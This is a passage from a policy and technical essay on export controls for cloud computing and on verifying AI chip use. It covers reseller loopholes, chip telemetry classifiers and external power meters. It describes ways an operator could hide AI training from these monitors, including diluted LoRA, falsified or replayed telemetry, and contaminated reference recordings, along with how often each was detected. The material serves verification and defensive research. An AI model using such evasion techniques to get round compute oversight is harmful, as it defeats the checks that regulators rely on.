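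Resellers buy computing in bulk from a cloud provider and sell it on in smaller amounts, often with local billing and support, which many honest customers want. The provider then knows who the reseller is but may not know who the users are. BIS complained in 2024 that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities, which left police with nobody to serve a legal demand on. The proposal would have made US providers ensure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks of their own. But BIS described a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. That description would not have covered a second reseller that bought from the first, and a customer can buy through any number of resellers.

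The November rule addresses this problem more broadly. It covers computing that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly", and to "or for" a company in the listed places, so using an intermediary does not by itself make the supply lawful. But the exporter or operator must still have "knowledge". With two or three resellers in between, the operator may only suspect that the computing is going to such a company. Its liability would then depend on whether a court found that it was aware of a high probability of this.

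Chinese procurement records show that buying through intermediaries was common. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to servers that used A100 and H100 chips, which Nvidia could not export to China. It got the account from a local firm for an unspecified project. Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's services because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba for its model GeoGPT.

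These cases are good evidence that state bodies used American clouds when they could not buy the chips, but weak evidence of military use. The sums were small, renting was legal at the time, and neither tender described military work. Buyers who want secrecy do not publish tenders, so we also can't tell from these records how often an army or its contractors did the same.

Foreign subsidiaries are the easiest of these arrangements to detect if the parent appears in company registers, and the ultimate-parent test exists for them. A group can respond by moving its headquarters to Singapore or Dubai, or by selling enough of a subsidiary to make another company the parent while keeping the contracts and staff in place. BIS expects data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places, which is a wider search than the licence test needs. That search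 would find a minority stake held by a Chinese arms maker, which would be a warning sign but would not necessarily bring the customer under the rule.

Checking identity can't separate military from civilian work when a university or company does both, even if its name, owner and headquarters are all correct. Shenzhen University's account could have served a medical project or a defence contract, and a complete KYC file would have been the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know which department and project a job belongs to. The customer can supply that information, but usually nobody else can confirm it.

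### Who the headquarters test catches

A customer's headquarters and ownership rarely change, and third parties keep records of them, so a provider can check them without opening the customer's files. The check also covers everything the customer does, so the provider doesn't have to judge each job separately. A customer willing to lie about its purpose would have to build and maintain a false corporate structure, which costs more than lying about a job and gives investigators something to find.

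Checking who the customer is flags some civilian workloads as military and misses some military ones. The cases below assume H200-class chips in a third-country data centre that has no other customers from the listed places.

| Customer | Does the data centre need a licence under the November rule? | Is the use military? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese hospital group trains a diagnostic model on 2,000 chips | Yes | No |
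| A Chinese retailer runs product recommendations on 2,000 chips | No, the exemption applies | No |
| A Chinese arms maker runs a targeting model on 300 chips | No, below the threshold | Yes |
| A Singapore-owned company uses 2,000 chips on a secret contract for the Chinese army | Only if the operator knows whom the work is for | Yes |
| An arms maker in a country without a US arms embargo uses 2,000 chips | No | Yes |

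The arms maker with 300 chips is the most important case for military use. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a large one, so the army's vehicle search, like much other military inference, would fall below the threshold. BIS wrote its rule for large AI models, and the threshold suits that purpose.

BIS defends the rule on those grounds, arguing that computing power on this scale can train and run models capable of supporting better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. On that view, the hospital group's current purpose matters little, because the group will gain skill from using the chips and perhaps a model that others can adapt. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so the state may override a company's sincere promise of civilian use. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee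 on competition with China, welcomed the rule for similar reasons, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

This is a coherent argument for withholding computing power from a rival country, but it means no longer separating military from civilian customers there. That hurts the hospital group and the data centres that would have served it. The group may still get its computing, since BIS reviews these licence applications case by case and can consider purpose. But the data centre has to apply first, and a small operator may find it easier to refuse Chinese customers altogether.

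Foreign customers can also choose providers that do not use American chips, the kind of loss that respondents warned of during the earlier consultation. This weakens the rule more if the alternatives are good. If Chinese companies can rent comparable computing at home, American providers lose both the sales and the records they would have kept.

The rule also has a geographical limit. It applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and BIS presents it as a measure about foreign data centres. Its wording does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips that have never left the United States. The restrictions on what American companies may support still apply, but they depend on the provider knowing that the work is for military intelligence or certain weapons. The Remote Access Security Act targets remote use itself, so it could close this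 gap.

BIS applies a test closer to military use in its "validated end user" programme, which foreign data centres can apply to join so that they can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile and current in August 2026, require the operator, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff in their professional roles to have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users. An operator in Singapore with a Chinese army contract would fail that condition, although it would pass a test based only on where it is headquartered. Officials can investigate a few large operators this thoroughly, but a provider with many thousands of customers would struggle to, because company registers list a business's owners and seldom its military contracts.

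## Telling training from inference with readings from the chip

Readings from a rented chip give some evidence of what it is doing, which a company register does not. AI chips constantly report telemetry, such as their power draw, memory use and temperature, and data centre engineers use it to find faults. Providers can usually use the same readings to tell training from inference. That would help enforce rules about training, such as the US restrictions on helping to train models for military intelligence, or a limit on the size of training runs.

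### Why training leaves a pattern

Suppose the army rents a chip to fine-tune its image model on pictures of tanks, while the insurer rents an identical chip to count crops with a model that is already trained. The insurer's chip runs only forward passes. The army's chip follows each forward pass with a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so each picture takes roughly three times as much computing as a forward pass alone.

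The army's chip then updates the parameters. It reads each one from memory, changes it slightly and writes it back, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. The arithmetic units wait for much of this time, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the clearest sign of training. Training also fills more memory, because the chip must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. If several chips train one model together, they exchange results at every step, which causes regular bursts of traffic.

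High activity alone does not show that a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran models on an Nvidia H100 in 286 ways that involved no training, and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 cases, or 35%, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. The ratio for a language model reading a long prompt was almost the same as for a model in training. A detector therefore has to follow how the readings change over time.

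Rahman and Tajdari also argue that energy use limits any attempt to disguise a workload, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running a finished model on it. But a company that only rents out the chip doesn't know how much text went through it, and training on one million words uses about as much energy as inference on three million. Energy use therefore limits how much training a customer could have done, but doesn't show whether the customer did any.

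### From nine readings to a probability

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, Nvidia's software library for monitoring its chips, to collect nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting them does not measurably slow the customer's work, whereas a detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used for a similar task adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. The readings contain none of the customer's code, data or parameters, which removes much of the privacy objection to monitoring rented machines.

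The software first cuts the readings into windows. In the main test each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every 15 seconds, so a window held 30 × 9 = 270 numbers. It then converts them into 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each reading, such as the mean, the maximum and the spread. Another 15 measure whether processor activity, power or memory use repeats after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. For power readings x₁, x₂ and so on, with mean x̄, the usual measure of repetition after k seconds is

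r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ (x_t − x̄)²

If a chip's power draw dips every ten seconds, r₁₀, the correlation between power readings taken ten seconds apart, will be high. The classifier's other features include the ratio of power to activity, the share of time the chip is idle and how quickly memory fills at the start of a job. Readings taken once a second cannot capture a cycle shorter than two seconds, so the dip in power after each training update often disappears from the data and the classifier has to rely on slower patterns.

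The features go into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether mean power is above a certain value, to reach a prediction. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes, and the forest averages their predictions into a probability that the workload is training. The system flags a window if this probability is above a cut-off, such as 0.5. A treaty inspector would probably set a lower cut-off than a provider that could lose honest customers over false alarms.

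For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests. The first separates AI from other work using all the features. The second separates training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not their absolute levels, so a customer can't pass off training as inference just by matching the power level of a chip that runs inference.

### Accuracy on ordinary and disguised work

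The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a large data centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers tested the classifier only on runs they had not used to train it.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training, and 97.4% of what it flagged was training. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of cases of inference or other permitted work. Cutting the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

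These figures would not carry over directly to a cloud provider. Most runs in the test were training, and a larger share of flags will be false where training is rarer. A provider would also have to combine many windows before acting. The insurer's chip would produce 5,760 windows a day at one every 15 seconds, and a 3.06% error rate would mean about 176 false flags. These errors would probably cluster, with a few unusual jobs flagged all day and most jobs never flagged.

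The classifier also has to work on chips that its developers have not sampled. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. The test was probably easier than it sounds, because many of the same jobs had also run on the training chips. But a classifier trained on a single consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data centre chips.

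Policy papers sometimes quote an older figure of 95%, which comes from experiments on identifying types of neural network, not on telling training from inference. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, labelled 3,430 training jobs on a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The task was to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was training, using one minute of seven chip readings. A random forest got 93% right using a minute from the middle of each job, but only 82% using the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, passed 95% by summarising the whole job instead of one minute.

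Ansari describes that result as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the data contained no inference to distinguish it from. The experiments show that readings can reveal whether a network is built for images or text. This doesn't separate the insurer from the army, since both use a network built for images. Heim and colleagues were cautious about the 95% accuracy figure for other reasons. The researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false positive means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The same concern applies to a 3% error rate.

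### Five rounds of disguise

In April 2026 Ansari rated this kind of classification as ready for use only with cooperative customers, because nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. In each of five rounds they designed new disguises, tried them on the existing classifier and retrained it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. They also trained the classifier without one family and tested it on that family, to estimate how it would do against a disguise that nobody had catalogued.

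| Round | Kind of disguise | Main cost to the customer | Detection before retraining | Detection of an unseen family after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uneven or reduced use of the chip | Slower training for the same rent | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Smaller use of memory, or imitation of other work | Smaller batches, time lost to decoy work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | Chip time spent on inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
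| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier methods, with idle periods | Several of these losses at once | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Work rearranged across up to eight chips | Delays while chips wait for each other | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | Chip time spent on inference, and sometimes limits on what the model can learn | 6–100% | 43–87% |

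Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught all later uses of it. A real evader would not supply examples, so the results for families of disguise the classifier had not seen are a better guide. These averaged 92.2% across the 20 families. Five families stayed below 90%, and only one of them, which combined heavy dilution with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), was below 50%.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in the large grids that hold a model's parameters. LoRA, another way to fine-tune, keeps each grid W fixed, trains two much thinner grids, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. The chip therefore has very little to update at each step, so the dip in power is short. When the customer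 also surrounds each update with plenty of inference, the classifier detects only 43% of the training.

This disguise uses extra chip time. If one training batch takes three units of computing, and the customer hides it among 20 inference batches of one unit each, only 3 of every 23 units go to training, so the job takes nearly eight times as long. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such disguises make no economic sense for the largest models, which is convincing for training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months. But the army's fine-tuning job might take an hour on one chip, and the disguise would stretch it to nearly eight hours. If the army has real pictures to label in the meantime, the inference would also be useful.

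Large jobs are also harder to hide because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. The four families of disguise that rearranged this traffic all failed at least 99.6% of the time after retraining. But the tests used no more than eight chips, all in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect the traffic in larger clusters to be just as distinctive, but they haven't measured it.

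The study has other important limits. The researchers wrote all the disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit, and a skilled opponent might do better with its own low-level code for the chip. They tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020, which leaves out Google's and Huawei's. The permitted work did not include inference for many users at once, which is probably among the most common jobs at a cloud provider, so the false-positive rate for it is unknown.

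The fifth round also raises a problem of secrecy. Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the inner workings of the previous classifier, and detection fell as low as 6%. They describe this as a disaster for the regulator, comparable to theft of the classifier. A private provider might keep its classifier secret, but a state under inspection could reasonably ask how the inspectors decide it has broken an agreement. A full answer would give the state much the same advantage the evader had.

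### When the readings are false

All of these results assume that the readings are true. The readings reach the monitor through software, and whoever controls that software can invent them, or record them during an hour of inference and replay them while the chip trains. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can fix this, because even a perfect classifier would be working from false data. Ansari adds that the counters on existing chips were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering.

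How serious this is depends on who wants to cheat. In Rahman and Tajdari's threat model, a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The provider can take the readings itself, so the tenant has to change the job and accept the slowdown. An operator that answers to an outside regulator controls the whole machine, so it can alter the readings and leave the job as it is.

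The division is less clear on rented machines. Providers often give a virtual machine direct control of a chip, an arrangement called passthrough. Broadcom's support article *Passthrough NVIDIA GPU becomes unresponsive and disappears inside the virtual machine* describes a passthrough setup with Nvidia's driver installed inside the customer's own operating system. A request for readings then goes through software that the customer controls. The same is true of bare-metal rentals. On a managed training platform, the provider runs the software and can collect all nine readings without relying on the customer.

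Even with passthrough, the provider can still read the chip through the management controller, a small separate computer that servers usually contain. It monitors the hardware whether or not an operating system is running. According to a support note by the hardware vendor DataON, the controller continuously polls the chip, whose own firmware returns its temperature and power without involving the tenant's operating system. But this method provides only some of the nine readings, and the 98.2% accuracy depends on all nine.

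Nvidia's commercial monitoring software is better suited to finding faulty chips in a data centre than to helping an inspector detect hidden training. According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence service runs a small program on the host machine that streams readings to the cloud, and uses cryptographic checks to confirm the integrity of the chip. But a genuine chip does not guarantee that the program passes on the chip's readings unchanged. When Nvidia announced its plans for fleet monitoring, it also described the software as optional and installed by the customer.

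To monitor an operator, Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-resistant hardware that protects the readings at their source, signs them so that nobody can substitute or replay them, and verifies the monitoring software. Today's chips do not provide all of this. A meter outside the chip offers another check. On a desktop computer, the researchers compared the power the chip reported with the power measured at the wall. The rest of the computer accounted for 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some disguises, because managing them made the main processor work hard. The chip's own readings did not include that extra power.

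### Testing a chip whose readings nobody trusts

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to learn about a chip without using its reported readings. They considered several settings, including one in which an opponent controls both the computer and the chip. Their method sends the chip a puzzle that could not have been solved in advance and times the reply. If another job is using the chip, the reply should come late.

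Researchers built three kinds of timed puzzle. In the first, the chip searches for an input whose scrambled output, or hash, falls below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p guesses on average, but luck makes the time vary a lot, so the checker must time many replies. The second is a series of steps that the chip must do in order, which gives steadier times. The third is multiplying large matrices, which uses the same circuits that do most AI arithmetic. On two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100, running a language model alongside the puzzles delayed the replies, and larger models generally delayed them more.

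The puzzles use power and slow legitimate work if the checker runs them continuously, so the researchers also designed a memory test that runs only at random moments. They filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and requested a calculation that used the data. If the data had moved to the computer's ordinary memory, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds later. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay. The test uses little power but occupies most of the chip's memory throughout the monitoring, which would be a heavy burden on a paying customer.

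This approach removes the need to trust the readings, but gives much less information. It can indicate that a chip is busy or that something has displaced the test data from its memory. The competing jobs in the experiments were inference, and Monfared and colleagues did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. Their method for recognising hardware identifies only the type of chip, so an operator with a spare H100 could answer the puzzles on that chip while the declared one trained a model. The tests would be better suited to enforcing a rule that certain chips must stand idle than a rule that allows inference and forbids training.

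### The classes a detector can report

The detectors differ in what they measure, but each sorts computations into a short list of classes.

| Detector | Possible outputs |
|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or not training; in the two-stage version, training, inference or non-AI work |
| Tang and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues | One of 26 types of neural network |
| Monfared and colleagues | Chip busy or free; test data still in the chip's memory or moved out |
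| Gargiulo and Kulp, using a probe outside the chip | Training, inference or non-AI work |

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a probe outside the chip for the still narrower question of whether the current looks like the work the operator declared. None of these classes indicates a workload's purpose, so an army's fine-tuning on tanks and a botanist's fine-tuning on orchids would both be classified as training.

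## Measuring power from outside the chip

Every calculation on a chip uses electricity, so the power flowing through the chip's supply cable depends partly on its workload. The operator's software cannot falsify readings from a meter on that cable if the verifier owns the meter and has sealed it against tampering. To change the readings, the operator has to change the work itself, which usually slows it down.

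Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give another reason for keeping verification hardware separate from AI chips. Chip makers compete on speed and often sacrifice security for it, and fixing a flaw in the chips' security hardware could mean replacing millions of chips. A separate meter can be designed for one job, and inspectors could add it to existing data centres. But someone has to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Their probe also records only one quantity, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier used nine.

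A cloud provider could use the same equipment on its tenants. Because it owns the building, it could attach probes to the bare-metal machines it rents out, where the tenant controls the software that reports the chip's readings. Amodo Design, which supplied the chip for two of the experiments below, already runs machines fitted with probes for security researchers.

### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe is a coil that detects changes in current but not a steady current, so it shows how the chip's power rises and falls but not how much energy the chip uses. They ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads such as sorting and copying data. This gave 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million measurements a second.

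Their classifier uses two random forests in sequence, as Rahman and Tajdari's does. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal divides between fast and slow fluctuations. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen during training, compared with 55% for always giving the most common answer. The classifier doesn't need such an expensive instrument. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, because almost all of the useful signal lies in slower fluctuations.

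They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which produced another 680 recordings.

| Disguise | What the operator does | Training speed lost | Caught by a detector that has seen no disguises | Caught by a detector that has seen the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked update | Splits each parameter update into pieces with inference between them | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
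| Throttling | Holds the chip back during training | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution | Adds decoy inference between training steps | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | Trains only a small add-on to the model, among decoy inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Diluted LoRA, also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari, remained hard to detect. The update took up only about 1% of a recording, too little to shift features that the classifier calculates over the full five seconds.

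Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update directly. The rule compares the lowest point in the signal with its typical level:

dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

Steady inference gives a value near 0. Diluted LoRA typically gave about 0.68, meaning the current fluctuations briefly shrank to roughly a third of their usual strength. The rule relabels a recording as training if the dip is deep enough and consists mainly of slow fluctuations, which excludes moments when the chip is idle. With this rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose to 98–100%. The rule caused no extra false alarms on the researchers' ordinary recordings of inference, but they had set the cut-off to ensure this, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would do on other recordings.

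If the disguise cut training speed by 34% to 69%, the army's one-hour fine-tuning job would take between one and a half and three and a quarter hours, so the disguise would again be practical for a small job.

All of this comes from one chip, and the inference recordings covered only reading batches of text, not writing replies. Kimpson rebuilt the classifier from the published recordings and tried it on new ones. The version trained on disguised workloads passed every recording of a model writing text but flagged every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one run in which training shared the chip with inference. Kimpson's equipment and settings differed somewhat from the original, so this was not an exact replication. Still, every request to a language model begins with reading a prompt, and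 a provider could not use a detector that flags it as training.

### Checking the work against a declaration

In Kimpson's alternative, the operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip's current while it does that work, and from then on the verifier flags any readings that look different. The verifier does not need to know what forbidden work looks like.

Kimpson tested this on one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and idling. The software divides the measured current into five-second windows and scores each one with an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the recorded examples at random points. A few splits are enough to isolate an unusual window, so it gets a high score. The verifier sets the threshold so that 95% of the windows in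 a second set of recordings of declared work score below it. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The monitor was never trained on examples of forbidden work, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those disguised in five different ways. In a day-long test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within work declared as inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

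It also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 29 minutes of that time, and the alarm came while it was idle. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each busy chip. The disguises did not include diluted LoRA, and none was designed to beat this monitor.

#### How the check fails

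The check depends on the reference recordings, and one way it can fail is if the verifier leaves a declared workload out of them entirely. Any verifier would notice this mistake from the false alarms. For example, a monitor trained only on recordings of text generation was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because they give the verifier no warning. Kimpson simulated an operator who secretly trains a model for 90 seconds while the verifier makes the recordings that set the threshold. The simulation added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work. The threshold is meant to leave 5% of windows above it, but training made up 18 ÷ 358 = 5.03% of the total, so the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. Detection of the best-hidden run, in which training and inference shared the chip without pauses, fell to zero.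 The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work.

Testing the monitor with an ordinary training run would not have revealed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson recommends testing with training that resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden work would. The verifier should also watch the recordings being made and spread them over several days, because a reference taken from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

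The silent failure can happen without cheating. When Kimpson included idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to teach the monitor what was normal, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. The method suits an operator that runs a few fixed workloads under an agreement much better than it suits a public cloud, where thousands of customers change their software whenever they like and the verifier would need a recording of every permitted job.

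### How much computation a power reading can miss

A verifier may also want to know how much computing took place, for example to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. Each operation uses energy, so a chip's metered energy use should put an upper bound on how many operations it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that bound is when the operator is trying to cheat.

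Over a period of observation, the chip's energy use is the sum of three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E0

Here C_dec and C_cov are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_cov are the energy each kind uses per operation, and E0 is the energy the chip uses for everything except computing. The verifier sees only the total, E. It also knows C_dec, because the calculation assumes that another method has confirmed that the declared work ran.

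The energy cost per operation varies, and the operator can influence it. Multiplying zeros, for instance, uses about half as much energy as multiplying numbers that make many of the chip's switches flip. The verifier can't accuse an operator whose total could have come from honest work at the highest plausible cost. A cheater therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the energy saved on hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude, β, is the smaller of an energy cap and a capacity cap:

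β = min [ h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE0/(r_cov × C_max), γ(1 − h) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| β | Largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of C_max | The result |
| C_max | Most operations the chip could do in the period, in the number format of the declared work | 312 trillion a second × length of the period |
| h | Declared work as a share of C_max | The operator's choice, from 0 to 1 |
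| r_lo, r_hi | Lowest and highest energy cost of a declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔE0 | Gap between the lowest and highest plausible energy use apart from computing | 41.2 watts × length of the period |
| γ | Chip's top speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by its top speed in the declared format | 2 |

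The value of γ is 2 because an A100 can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers as on the 16-bit numbers of the declared work. If the declared work fills half of the chip's capacity, then h = 1/2 and the capacity cap is

γ(1 − h) = 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1

The operator has half the period free and can work twice as fast during that time, so it could hide as many operations as the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period.

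For the energy cap, the length of the period cancels out:

(1/2 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51) + (41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312)) = 1.07 + 0.26 = 1.33

The capacity cap is smaller, so β = 1. As the operator declares more work, the energy cap rises, because more honest work can hide more undeclared work, while the capacity cap falls. The worst case is β = 1.16, where the two caps are equal and declared work fills about 42% of the chip.

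A power reading alone could thus miss more work than the chip could have done in the declared format over the entire period. This worst case may overstate what a cheater could achieve, since it assumes that all the energy requirements take their most favourable values together. To test an actual schedule, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same declared work twice, first with data that took a lot of energy to process, then with data that took little, using the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The two runs used almost the same energy, yet the second hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and the worst case of 1.16.

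If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own chips to measure the energy it uses, β falls to 0.34. But this works only if the verifier knows the speed and voltage at which the operator's chip ran, and no method for establishing them is ready for use. Without that knowledge, β stays at about 1. If the verifier has it and also assumes that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a real language model's calculations, which it can't check, β falls to 0.071. Also excluding the low idle power of a chip that has not yet started work lowers β to 0.059. If a trusted device on site also measured the power used for everything other than computing, β would fall to about 0.030.

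A β of 0.059 would still leave nearly 6% of the chip's capacity unaccounted for. If the figure held across 1,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 59 of them, far more than the army needs to fine-tune an image model. But Kimpson and colleagues calculated this for only one chip, and they took their energy figures from the A100's own counter under laboratory conditions. An outside meter would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would increase the uncertainty.

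### Metering a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. One meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper, and it might pick up a signal from large training runs. The chips in such a run calculate together and then exchange results together, and their power drops during each exchange, about once a second.

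*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm drifts when overheated chips or busy network links slow the run down, sometimes for hours, so looking for a peak at one fixed frequency isn't enough. In the paper's simulations, a fixed-frequency test caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately.

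Their detector instead follows the rhythm as it moves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the best path from frame to frame:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's frequency in frame j, and L(k_j, j) is the strength of that frequency compared with the others in the same frame. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalizes jumps between frequencies. A training run gives a strong signal along a smooth path, so its score V is high. The signal from inference for many users fluctuates at many frequencies at once, so its score is low.

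With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of cases, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Some existing meters would be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a system that reads its most important electrical equipment at most once every three seconds.

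Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked well. In that one, the operator randomly varies how much data the chips process before each exchange, which makes the steps irregular. In its strongest form, this method hid the rhythm in 73% of five-minute recordings. A verifier who combined the evidence from a whole day still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The method doesn't slow the chips, but it makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a model of 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

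The main weakness of this work is that all its power recordings were simulated. The researchers based the training simulation on published descriptions of data centre power, but they had to devise the inference simulation themselves. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) had already reported real measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 chips, taken ten times a second, but it too used a model to scale them up to a whole building.

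The detector also responds to rhythms that don't come from training, so a scientific program with a regular cycle or a large batch of inference could set it off. Small jobs are hard to detect. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, so a meter on the building would have no realistic chance of finding the army's fine-tuning job among the other loads.

#### When the operator smooths its power for honest reasons

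The detector relies on swings in power demand, but data centres have good reasons to remove them, because sudden swings can damage electrical equipment and destabilise the grid. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power can fall by 80% almost instantly when the chips exchange results. The paper proposes a power supply that would spread such swings over thirty seconds or more. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also describes grid-connection requirements that would limit how much a data centre's demand may oscillate.

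If batteries do the smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither helps if the smoothing happens inside the chip. In the 100-megawatt cluster, software gives the chips dummy calculations to keep their power steady during the exchanges. This removed the training pulses from the cluster's power completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. A verifier who found no pulses there could not tell whether the operator was hiding a training run or protecting the grid. An agreement could require the operator to switch the smoothing off for tests, but the power company might object.

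### Looking for undeclared sites from the grid

All of these methods assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks whether electricity companies could find undeclared chips. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips, the most that one draft treaty would let an owner keep unregistered. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes.

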